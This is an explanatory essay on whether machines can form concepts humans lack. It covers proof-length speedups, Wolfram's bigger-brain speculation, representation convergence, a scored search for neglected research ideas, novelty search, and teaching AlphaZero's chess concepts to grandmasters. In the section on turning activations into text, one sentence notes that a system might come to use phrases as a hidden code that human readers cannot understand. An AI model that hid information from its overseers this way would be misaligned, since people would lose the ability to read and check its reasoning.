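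In a 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to find proofs. A computer can always find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by checking every string up to that length. Aaronson notes that for *n* = 1,000, the stars would burn out long before the computer finished. Gödel saw that nobody had ruled out a much faster method, and that if one existed, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

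His question grew into the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nearly all complexity theorists assume the answer is no, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, people can sometimes quickly check an answer they could not have found in any reasonable time, just as they can check a completed jigsaw at a glance.

### Proofs that are short only in a stronger system

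How long a proof has to be also depends on what the prover may assume. Gödel was the first to study the lengths of proofs, in one short paper of 1936, according to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021). He announced there, without proof, that some theorems have enormously shorter proofs in a stronger formal system, meaning one with more powerful axioms or rules. Cavagnetto's *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* lists several mathematicians who later supplied a proof. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) contains the first known proof of Gödel's claim about a series of systems in which the lowest deals only with numbers, the next also deals with sets of numbers, and so on.

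A stronger system can shorten proofs by more than any limit a computer could calculate. Take any computable rule that turns a number into a larger one, such as squaring it or raising 10 to that power. Some theorem has a proof in the stronger system so short that applying the rule to its length still gives a number smaller than the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the weaker system.

One example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If there were a shorter proof, the sentence would be false, and anyone could use that proof to show this within Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true.

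One can also prove the sentence within Peano arithmetic, by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it. Nobody could write this proof down, because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a mathematician who adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove the sentence in a few lines, using the argument in the previous paragraph.

Harvey Friedman found less contrived examples. One concerns lists of tree-shaped diagrams in which the permitted size grows slowly along the list. The theorem is that if the list is long enough, some diagram will fit inside a later one. The proof is short if it can use sets of numbers, but in Peano arithmetic the length of the shortest proof is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

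Two minds could therefore both prove the same theorem in principle, although one could finish in an afternoon and the other never could in practice. This is a serious difficulty for the view that speed and memory matter little, since no technology could supply enough of either for the long proof. People found these examples, however, and they use the short proofs, which are available to anyone who accepts the stronger system's axioms.

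The difficulty is knowing which axioms to accept. Another of Gödel's theorems shows that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so a mathematician who adds its consistency as an axiom needs another reason to believe it. A mind that found some further principle obvious might offer people short proofs that start from it. If the principle looked to them like a bare assertion, they could check every step and still have no reason to believe the conclusion. The theory does not show that such a mind exists, or how long a proof of any particular statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, would have to be.

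### What a larger brain might add

A mind can also fall short because it cannot consider enough at once. Wolfram (2025), in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, agrees with Deutsch that computing systems above a low threshold are all capable of equally sophisticated computation. But he thinks brains do something more limited. For many systems, the only general way to find out what will happen is to run through every step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. An animal cannot wait that long to decide where to go, so brains depend on regularities that let them skip steps. For example, a person can catch a ball without working out the motion of its atoms. Wolfram calls these regularities pockets of reducibility, and he sees concepts as ways of capturing them.

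Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a brain with many more neurons than the 100 billion in a human brain might use millions. It would probably also have a larger working memory, which in human adults holds perhaps five to seven items at a time. It could then follow more deeply nested sentences and build more layers of abstract ideas on top of one another. People already meet such limits in practical tasks. They can fly helicopters, but they could not fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying.

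Wolfram compares a person listening to a larger mind to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only "sit" or "fetch". But he expects that the larger mind could give people a rough version in their own terms, which no philosopher can do for a dog. In about four decades of designing a programming language, he has also found that most higher abstractions stop seeming strange once he understands them.

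His essay is speculative, and he admits he has no way of knowing how many concepts would be useful. But it plausibly explains how people could be unable to understand another mind even if they could carry out all its computations. Paper can store any number of intermediate results, but someone still has to hold the main parts of an idea in mind at once to see how they fit.

### Counting properties and descriptions

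Wolfram says that today's neural networks can easily contain millions of clusters of activity that might count as concepts, most of them without a matching word in any human language. Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show how large the gap between words and possible distinctions could be. They define a property as any way of dividing a network's internal states into those that have it and those that don't, and a description as any finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code.

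If the network has infinitely many possible states, some of its properties have no description. We can list all the descriptions, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order, and match each one with a different state. We can then build a new property from these pairs: if a description applies to its matching state, that state lacks the property, and otherwise the state has it. The new property differs from each description on the list about at least one state, so none of them describes it. Georg Cantor used this method in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite collections are larger than others.

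Physical computers have finitely many states, so each of their properties has a description, if only a list of the states that have it. But that list can be too long. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Each state either has a given property or lacks it, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are only about 10²⁰⁰ strings of up to 100 characters. Even if each string described a different property, they would cover fewer than one property in 10¹⁰⁸.

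The gap is easy to close for ten units, because there are enough strings of up to 155 characters, about two lines of print, to give each property its own. It is much harder to close for 300 units, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A list with an entry for each state would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Better notation would not help much. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the standard result that, for all but about one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s, the shortest computer program that prints the string is at most ten digits shorter than the string itself. A property of the ten units is a string of 1,024 digits, one for each state, so hardly any of these properties can be described much more briefly than by listing every digit.

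Little follows from this about thoughts beyond human reach. Ten light switches also have 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties, and they have no thoughts. Almost all of those properties are arbitrary, like one chosen by tossing a coin for each of the switches' 1,024 states. Nothing depends on them, and no mind has any use for them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave experiments to determine which properties a network uses. The argument would also apply to human brains, which have far more properties than anyone could describe, yet nobody concludes from this that people have thoughts beyond human reach.

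A useful concept probably has a fairly short description, because it captures a regularity, and regularities make things easier to describe. But the length of a description depends partly on the language. Hu notes that switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That amount may be small for two computer languages but very large for two minds. In his example, an English speaker can explain what a horse is in one word to anyone who already knows horses, but in a place that has none she must describe the animal's anatomy, behaviour and differences from other animals. Similarly, a concept could be simple for a machine and still take people years to learn.

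### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The vast number of possible concepts would hardly matter if every capable learner settled on much the same ones. Human societies provide some evidence of this. Hu observes that peoples on different continents, with no contact, arrived at something like the concept of water. But they all had human bodies and needed to drink, so learners without those things in common may not agree in the same way.

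The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2021, extends this to minds in general. According to the hypothesis, a wide range of learners would find the same concepts, because only a small part of the detail in any system makes a difference further away. The molecules in a tank of gas move in ways far too complicated to track, but an engineer across the room needs to know only the temperature, the pressure and a few other quantities.

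Wolfram gives a reason to expect less agreement. He thinks there are infinitely many useful regularities and that the ones people have found reflect the path their history happened to take. Two brains of similar size in similar surroundings should be able to translate each other's concepts, but a creature that sensed mainly the flow of fluids might have little use for the idea of an object. The two views are compatible if learners agree about the regularities they all have to deal with and differ about the rest.

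Researchers can now test the question with neural networks, by giving two networks the same items and comparing which items each treats as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Pierucci and colleagues describe it as the idea that models tend towards one shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn different tasks from different kinds of data, such as text and images.

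Gröger, Wen and Brbić later found that the evidence for this was much weaker once they adjusted the similarity measures for model size. The remaining agreement was local, meaning that models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours. Two models might both place spaniels next to terriers, for example, and violins next to cellos, but arrange the larger groups quite differently. If models agree only locally, people may be able to match many of a machine's individual concepts with their own and still be mistaken about how it organises them.

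Even the local agreement may be weaker evidence about the world than it seems. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so two of them may agree because they learned from similar text. Networks that learn from other kinds of data provide a better test. Pierucci and colleagues cite a network that learned to arrange molecules by smell. Its arrangement also predicted how the receptors, nervous systems and behaviour of distantly related animals would respond to those molecules. The animals did not learn from human descriptions, so this is good evidence that some ways of grouping smells do not depend on how people describe them.

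Separately built machines may learn the same distinction even if people don't make it. Suppose that two laboratories each build an electronic nose, which identifies chemicals from the responses of a set of gas sensors, and that both devices learn to separate two mixtures that smell the same to everyone. This would be a reason to think that the distinction was real, but not that people had a concept for it or could acquire one. Pierucci and colleagues point out that independently trained systems could converge on a distinction that has no adequate description in human terms. Researchers have to look inside particular machines to find out whether any have done so.

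## Searching for sound ideas that people are unlikely to reach

Some ideas that nobody has had would be easy to understand once stated, such as a cure for cracked fillings that dentists miss because they don't read metallurgy journals. Such ideas are hard to search for because staying close to what researchers already write will mostly turn up ideas they would soon have had anyway, while ignoring their work will mostly produce nonsense.

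Artiles and colleagues try to avoid both problems by scoring each possible idea separately for coherence and availability. They tested this on research about language models.

### From papers to idea atoms

They collected 16,068 papers on language models from nine conferences held between 2017 and 2025. They chose a narrow field so that the collection would be nearly complete. Otherwise an idea might look neglected only because the papers about it were missing.

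A language model condensed each paper to about two pages on its methods, then to short statements that each describe one technique and its purpose. Many of the 82,255 statements describe the same technique in different words, so a clustering program sorted them by meaning into 273 groups, which Artiles and colleagues call idea atoms. One atom is the use of formal grammars to generate artificial test problems. Another is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often misses that B is A. The average paper contains 3.38 atoms, so the researchers treat a research idea as a set of three.

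The coherence model learns which atoms go together in papers by predicting each atom from those before it, as a language model does with words. A combination scores highly if its atoms are easy to predict from one another. The score therefore measures how closely the combination resembles published research, not whether the idea would work.

The availability model learns from authors' repertoires, meaning all the atoms in each author's papers. During training, the program hides a few atoms from an author's repertoire, and the model has to match them to the right author using only the remaining atoms. The hidden and remaining atoms never overlap, so the model has to learn which techniques the same people tend to use.

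To score a new set of atoms, the model compares it with the repertoires of nearly 40,000 authors and takes the median score of the ten that fit best. If it used only the best fit, one prolific author could make a combination look available when nobody else was close to it. One author, for example, has used 145 of the 273 atoms.

### Ranking the combinations

The final score combines the two:

F = (1 − b) z_C + b z_U

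Here z_C is how many standard deviations a combination's coherence lies above the average for all the candidates, and z_U is the same for its unavailability. The number b, between 0 and 1, sets how much unavailability counts. At b = 0 the combinations most like existing papers rank highest, and at b = 1 those furthest from any group of authors do, whether or not they make sense.

Suppose that combination A is typical of the field, and that B is a little odd but few researchers are in a position to think of it:

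| Combination | z_C | z_U | F at b = 0.2 | F at b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 1.14 |

At b = 0.7, for example, B scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.14. A ranks higher than B only when b is below 0.35.

Artiles and colleagues scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three and kept the top 300 at b = 0.7. They chose 0.7 after language models judged sample proposals at different values of b, and they gave originality about twice as much weight as coherence. At 0.8 the proposals were slightly more original, but they were rated less coherent than random combinations.

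Finally, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 turned each set into a written proposal. One set combined formal grammars, tests of whether a model's explanations reflect how it reached its answers, and training in which a model learns from its own checked work. The proposal was to generate problems from a grammar, so that the correct answers are known, and to train a model on its own correct solutions while testing its explanations. This sounds like an ordinary research project, which is to be expected because the method rewards resemblance to published papers. Another set combined simulated personalities with two atoms that describe nearly the same mathematical trick, so it contained only two distinct ideas.

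### Testing the scores on later papers

The best test would be to wait and see whether the neglected ideas prove fruitful, but that would take many years. Artiles and colleagues ran a one-year version of this test. They rebuilt the system using only papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. They checked how many of the 2,424 sets found in 2025 papers were among the system's top 10,000.

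With b = 0, the top 10,000 included 762 of them, 35.9 times as many as the 21 or so that a random choice would have included. This is a good result for the coherence model, but availability plays no part in the ranking at b = 0, and 733 of the 762 were sets whose atoms had already appeared together in an earlier paper.

The harder task was to predict the 1,411 sets whose atoms had never appeared together before. At b = 0 the system found 29 of them, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Increasing b to 0.4 raised this to 40, or 3.24 times chance, although total hits fell to 453. Some weight on unavailability therefore helps to find combinations of atoms that have not appeared together before.

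At b = 0.7, the value used to generate the 300 ideas, the system found only 10 of the 2,424 sets, about half as many as expected by chance. This result doesn't show whether the ideas chosen at this setting are good or bad, because researchers probably won't publish an idea within a year if no group of authors is in a position to have it, or if it is bad. The most encouraging case is *Judge Decoding*, a 2025 paper that its conference selected for a talk. Its combination ranked 1,489th at b = 0, first at b = 0.5 and 21st at b = 0.7.

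Artiles and colleagues also tested the availability model separately, on 2,779 authors who were new to the collection in 2025. For each author, they hid three atoms that the author had used in different papers but never together. They then gave the model the rest of the author's work and had it choose between this combination and another author's. It chose correctly about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they hid one of the author's real papers instead, it was right only 55% of the time. The model has learned something about which ideas are within a researcher's reach, but not much.

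### Asking a model, or choosing at random

An easier method is to ask a language model for new ideas. Artiles and colleagues gave the list of atoms to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model 300 separate times for a novel but feasible combination. Both models most often chose sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts mixed together in a network's activity, and Claude included them in 43% of its answers. The two models also had 20 complete combinations in common, whereas two random selections of the same size would almost certainly have had none.

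Random choice gives variety but loses coherence, and it is a surprisingly poor way to find neglected ideas. This field is so crowded that most random combinations are still close to what some group of authors does. On average, the random combinations were more available than the 300 selected using the scores.

Claude wrote up the combinations from every method, so that differences in writing would not affect the comparison. The first column of results below estimates how many of the 300 ideas are distinct, after allowing for overlaps.

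| Method | Distinct ideas | Human rating out of 5 | Wins when a model compared proposals | Standing of finished reports (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and availability scores | 225 | 4.03 | 55.6% | 0.633 |
| Claude, asked separately | 57 | 4.03 | 48.9% | 0.574 |
| Gemini, asked separately | 97 | 3.68 | 54.4% | 0.495 |
| Random choice | 250 | 3.75 | 41.1% | 0.295 |

The advantage in variety depends on how the model is prompted. When Claude produced all 300 combinations in one answer, which kept its earlier suggestions in context, the number of distinct ideas rose from 57 to 198, though nobody rated their quality.

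The human ratings came from ten people with postgraduate degrees in computing. Each read one proposal from each method without knowing which was which, so there were ten proposals per method. They rated random combinations slightly higher than Gemini's. Ten proposals may be too few to show a difference between the methods, or Claude may be able to make almost any three techniques sound like a sensible project.

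For the next column, GPT-5.5 compared pairs of proposals drawn from 50 per method, with instructions to prefer plausible ideas that researchers would be unlikely to propose. The scores are designed to find the same kind of idea, so their narrow lead over Gemini is not strong evidence of quality.

The last column comes from a more demanding test. An automated research system ran small experiments on ten ideas from each method and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 compared. Two of the random ideas were unworkable and the rest mostly ranked low, which suggests that coherence matters more once somebody tries to carry out an idea. Claude's ideas also became more alike during the research. Only two of the ten were initially about networks' internal features, but eight of the resulting reports were, compared with none of the reports based on the scores.

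To check GPT-5.5's judgement, Artiles and colleagues asked 50 experts to compare some of the same reports. GPT-5.5's choices matched an individual expert's 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model seems to judge about as well as an expert, but the experts often disagreed about which reports were better, and a proposal's real value is even harder to establish.

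### What the scores leave out

Publications are an imperfect guide to what researchers can think of. They leave out private reading and failed attempts, so a combination may be missing from the literature because several people tried it and it didn't work. Researchers also avoid some ideas because they would be dangerous, and the scores don't separate these from ideas that nobody has had. In fields whose results could do serious harm, Artiles and colleagues therefore advise against using the method until someone has studied the risks.

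It is also unclear how well the method would work outside research on language models, and a complete collection of papers may be harder to assemble in other fields. Tests by other groups would be valuable because two members of the team co-founded Tiptree, which funded the work and sells tools for finding research ideas.

The method is also limited to recombining atoms already in the literature. It could not have arrived at radioactivity from the physics papers of the 1880s, because none of them described it.

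### Rewarding whatever is new

Some searches do not need a list of parts. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes an evolutionary program that searched for small neural networks able to steer simulated robots through a maze. The program produced many networks, tested each one, and made altered copies of the most successful. Such programs normally measure success by how close a robot finishes to the goal. This fails if the maze has a dead end near the goal, because robots stuck there score well, while a robot that starts along the right route scores badly until it has gone most of the way. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a finger trap, which tightens when people pull and loosens only when they push their fingers further in.

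Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. The program records where earlier robots finished and scores each new robot by its average distance from the nearest of those places. A robot scores 2 if the three nearest are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, and 10 if they are 8, 10 and 12 metres away, even if it finished further from the goal. Once robots have reached all the easy places, a new robot can score well only by reaching a difficult one, and eventually one of those is the goal.

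In the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while the usual method, which rewards getting closer to the goal, succeeded in 3. Picking at random which robots to copy succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal did not help. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports similar results for an even more deceptive maze. Novelty search solved it in 48 of 100 runs, and the usual method never did. A variant that rewards behaviour that differs from what one would predict from recent generations solved it in 67.

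These results suggest that reaching a good idea may require first exploring others that look useless. If so, researchers who pursue only what helps with their present problem will miss it. But novelty search needs limits on what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could keep finishing in new places outside without learning anything about the maze. Research ideas are more like the maze without those walls, since there are endless new but worthless proposals. In Artiles and colleagues' method, the coherence score limits the search as the walls did.

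Novelty search also requires someone to decide which differences count. In one experiment, Lehman and Stanley recorded only how far each robot finished from the goal, so two robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as the same. Novelty search then succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. The designers of a similar search for research ideas would have to decide which differences between ideas matter, and they might overlook the important ones. They would also need a way to recognise success, which is easy in a maze but not in most research.

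### Between the concepts people have named

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, Wolfram looks for unfamiliar ideas in the gaps between familiar ones. His image generator turns a caption such as "a cat in a party hat" into an array of 2,304 numbers and draws a matching picture. He can also change the numbers directly to make pictures without a caption. Small changes produce recognisable cats, larger changes produce strange ones, and still larger changes produce patterns unrelated to cats. He pictures the concepts people have words for as small islands in a vast "interconcept space".

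Wolfram estimates that the cat's island takes up about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the whole space. The fraction is this small mostly because the space has so many dimensions, so it doesn't show that people have named almost nothing. A region half as wide as the whole in every direction fills a quarter of a square, an eighth of a cube, and only about 10⁻⁶⁹⁴ of a space with 2,304 dimensions. An island could therefore stretch more than halfway across the space in every direction and still take up only 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of it.

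Interconcept space is also still anchored to human concepts, as Wolfram notes. The generator learned from billions of pictures on the web. When he generates pictures from random points in the space and can recognise anything in them, it is usually people.

To get further from human thinking, he alters the network itself, for example by switching off one of its 391 modules at a time. Some of these changes affect only the cat's expression, while others leave only noise. He suggests that the pictures show what an alien mind might imagine. But he also compares the changes to strokes and tumours, and a strange picture could just as well come from a damaged mind.

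Wolfram's most persuasive example is from history. Craftsmen were making mosaics with nested patterns in the early 1200s, but he says that nobody studied such patterns systematically until the theory of fractals appeared in the twentieth century. Some of his strange pictures might likewise contain regularities that people will one day name and find useful, but nothing in the pictures shows which ones do. Researchers who look for concepts inside game-playing programs can at least check whether a concept helps to win games.

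### Imagining other inquirers

People can also look for neglected ideas by imagining a mind very different from their own and asking what it would find obvious. A creature that sensed mainly the flow of fluids, for example, might see the traffic jam on a busy road as the main object and the cars as a detail. This is a good idea, and engineers do analyse jams as waves that travel backwards through the traffic.

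A person imagines all of the creature's thoughts, so this method can't produce a thought that people are unable to have. That doesn't matter when the aim is to find ideas that people could understand. The greater weakness is that the exercise doesn't show which ideas are sound and which are merely entertaining. The traffic example is convincing only because engineers had already tested the idea.

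Fiction can also make readers consider which ideas a more intelligent mind would miss. "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), a very short story published in *Nature*, describes a future in which genetically modified "metahumans" dominate science. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Ted Chiang* entry, the metahumans increasingly share their findings only by digital transfer between brains, so the journals are left to print second-hand accounts in human language.

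The narrator argues that ordinary people should continue their own research. For example, they might look for a treatment that would gradually raise their minds to the metahuman level, though "it might not even occur to metahumans to explore it". Metahumans could presumably understand the idea, but they don't need the treatment.

Availability therefore depends on a mind's interests and habits as well as its intelligence. AI systems have habits too, as Claude's repeated choice of sparse autoencoders shows. Researchers could reverse Artiles and colleagues' method by training the availability model on what AI systems propose. The highest-ranked combinations would then be ideas that AI systems are likely to overlook, and people could work on those.

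## Finding a machine's concepts and teaching them to people

Games are a good place to look for concepts that machines have and people lack. The best programs play chess and Go far better than any human. Players have written about both games for centuries, which makes it easier to tell whether a program's idea is new.

### Learning from a program's moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and it turned out to be exceptionally strong. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and David Silver, who led the project, said it had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. People could still see afterwards that the move worked.

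In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals made significantly better decisions after programs became stronger than humans. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. This doesn't show exactly what the players had learned. They may have acquired new concepts, memorised particular moves, or become more willing to break with tradition.

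### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to take new concepts directly from a chess program and teach them to leading players. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Much of what it learned is still familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside the trained network. Schut and colleagues therefore needed a way to find concepts without naming them in advance and to set aside the ones people already had.

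For each position on the board, every layer of AlphaZero's network computes a list of numbers called activations. The 19th layer produces 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of 16,384 numbers, called the concept vector. To score a position for that concept, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the results.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by exploring possible sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues take the sequence it preferred and a worse one that it also explored, and look for the simplest vector that gives the preferred sequence the higher score at every step:

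minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small forces most of the numbers to zero, so the vector uses only a few activations. Solving this on a computer also requires a minimum gap between the scores, because otherwise a vector of zeros would meet every condition.

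Suppose the layer had only three activations. After the first move, they are 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred sequence and 3, 1 and 1 in the worse one. After the second, they are 4, 6 and 0 in the preferred sequence and 4, 2 and 3 in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) scores the preferred sequence 5 against 1 and then 6 against 2, so it meets both conditions. The vector (1, 0, 0) fails because it scores the preferred sequence 2 against 3 after the first move.

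Problems of this form are convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution. Schut and colleagues add conditions by comparing the preferred sequence with several worse ones, including some that branch off later. This makes the vector less likely to capture an accident of one comparison or a mixture of unrelated ideas. If the plan seems aimed at avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

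They applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The difference between them is something AlphaZero learned late in training, when it was already a very strong player.

### Choosing concepts that are teachable and new

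Most of the vectors were useless for teaching, because they captured familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each concept to a weaker machine. They collected positions that met all the conditions for the concept, and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version to match the final version's moves in some of the positions and then tested it on others.

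Students that trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they were as good at the concept as AlphaZero was after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. They also improved more than the other students on the random positions, so training on the selected positions may have improved their chess in general as well as their grasp of the concept.

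The result is some evidence that AlphaZero's surprising moves come from more than calculating further ahead than people can. The test compared the moves that the networks produced without any search, so the students must have learned to recognise something in the positions. But a student network with the same design as its teacher might easily learn things that a person could not.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and Schut and colleagues then tested the rest for novelty. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions in the 19th layer and 6,771 in the layer that proposes moves, compared with 7,857 and 6,544 for the human games. AlphaZero's games seem to contain some things that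 human games don't.

To judge a single concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from a limited number of directions taken from the human games, and then from the same number taken from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference in error:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors are 0.30 and 0.22, for example, the score is 0.08. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This test removed a further 27.1%, leaving only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

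The novelty score measures what appears in human games, but people also understand ideas they rarely get to play. A grandmaster may know a plan well but never use it because her opponents know how to prevent it. Schut and colleagues also analyse the human games with AlphaZero's network, which may miss distinctions that matter to human players. The score is a reasonable way to pick candidates, but only people could show whether the concepts were new to them.

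### Teaching four grandmasters

In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook (Rxh5), as one of the grandmasters does in the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's edge of the board (Qc1) so that the pieces can regroup on the other side. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

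Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

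| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three.

With only four puzzles before and four after, the result for any single concept means very little. A player who learned nothing and always had a 40% chance of solving a puzzle would do better on the second set about 36% of the time, and worse just as often. The average gain across all 13 concepts was 0.85 puzzles, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 (an estimate of how far the average is likely to be off by chance). That seems too small, because by the usual formula, eight improvements and two declines with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard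 error of at least 0.3. The overall gain is still probably not due to luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figures suggest.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might learn to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. Unlike the experiment with machine students, the one with grandmasters had no comparison group that learned from random positions. If other grandmasters had improved as much by studying random examples of AlphaZero's play, the particular concepts would have made no difference. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed.

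The puzzles do show the sort of thing the grandmasters were missing. In one, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king slightly exposed, so some moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

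Chess players know about provoking weaknesses, sacrificing queens and exposing kings. The combination of these surprised the grandmaster, who could follow it once AlphaZero's moves were on the board. This is an example of an idea that people are unlikely to have but can understand. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

It is harder to say what this puzzle shares with the others in the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that all of them use the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they admit the link may not be clear. They also measured how the concept vector relates to vectors for concepts people have already named, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A grandmaster could learn to find the right moves without being able to say why they are right, just as people can often recognise a composer's style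 before they can describe it.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught concepts through examples to avoid having to describe them, but they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for coining such words systematically. They think people and machines have different concepts, so understanding a machine is partly a problem of communication. New words could let people refer to a machine's concepts, control them, and teach the machine human concepts more precisely.

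Hewitt and colleagues want words for machine concepts to be neither too detailed nor too general, as useful human words are. Chess players, for example, borrowed the German word *zugzwang* for a position in which a player would be fine if she could pass, but any move will hurt her. A separate word for each such position would be too specific to reuse, while "bad position" would leave out that the problem is having to move.

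They demonstrated the idea with one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples show that a new word can give people finer control over a machine, but not that it can teach them a concept they lack. Someone who doesn't know the word *zugzwang* can have it explained in familiar terms. If a machine's concept couldn't be explained that way, people would have to learn the word for it from examples of its use, as the grandmasters learned from puzzles.

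### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to have a machine describe its own activations. Pierucci and colleagues discuss two versions. One, the natural language autoencoder developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, turns activations into a description in ordinary language, then tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description has kept.

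Researchers can roughly measure how much of a network's activity fits into words by reconstructing the activations from a written description and comparing them with the originals. If the activations were 3 and 4 and the reconstruction gave 3 and 0, the description would have preserved the first number and lost the second. Researchers can search the lost part for concepts that people don't have, but it might also be random variation or a familiar concept that the system failed to describe. A good reconstruction can also mislead, because the system might come to use certain phrases as a code that carries the information without human readers understanding it.

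Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) use a method called the Jacobian lens to find patterns of a model's internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in its text. They call the set of these patterns J-space and compare it to a global workspace, an idea from the psychology of consciousness in which some information in the brain becomes available to many mental processes at once, including speech.

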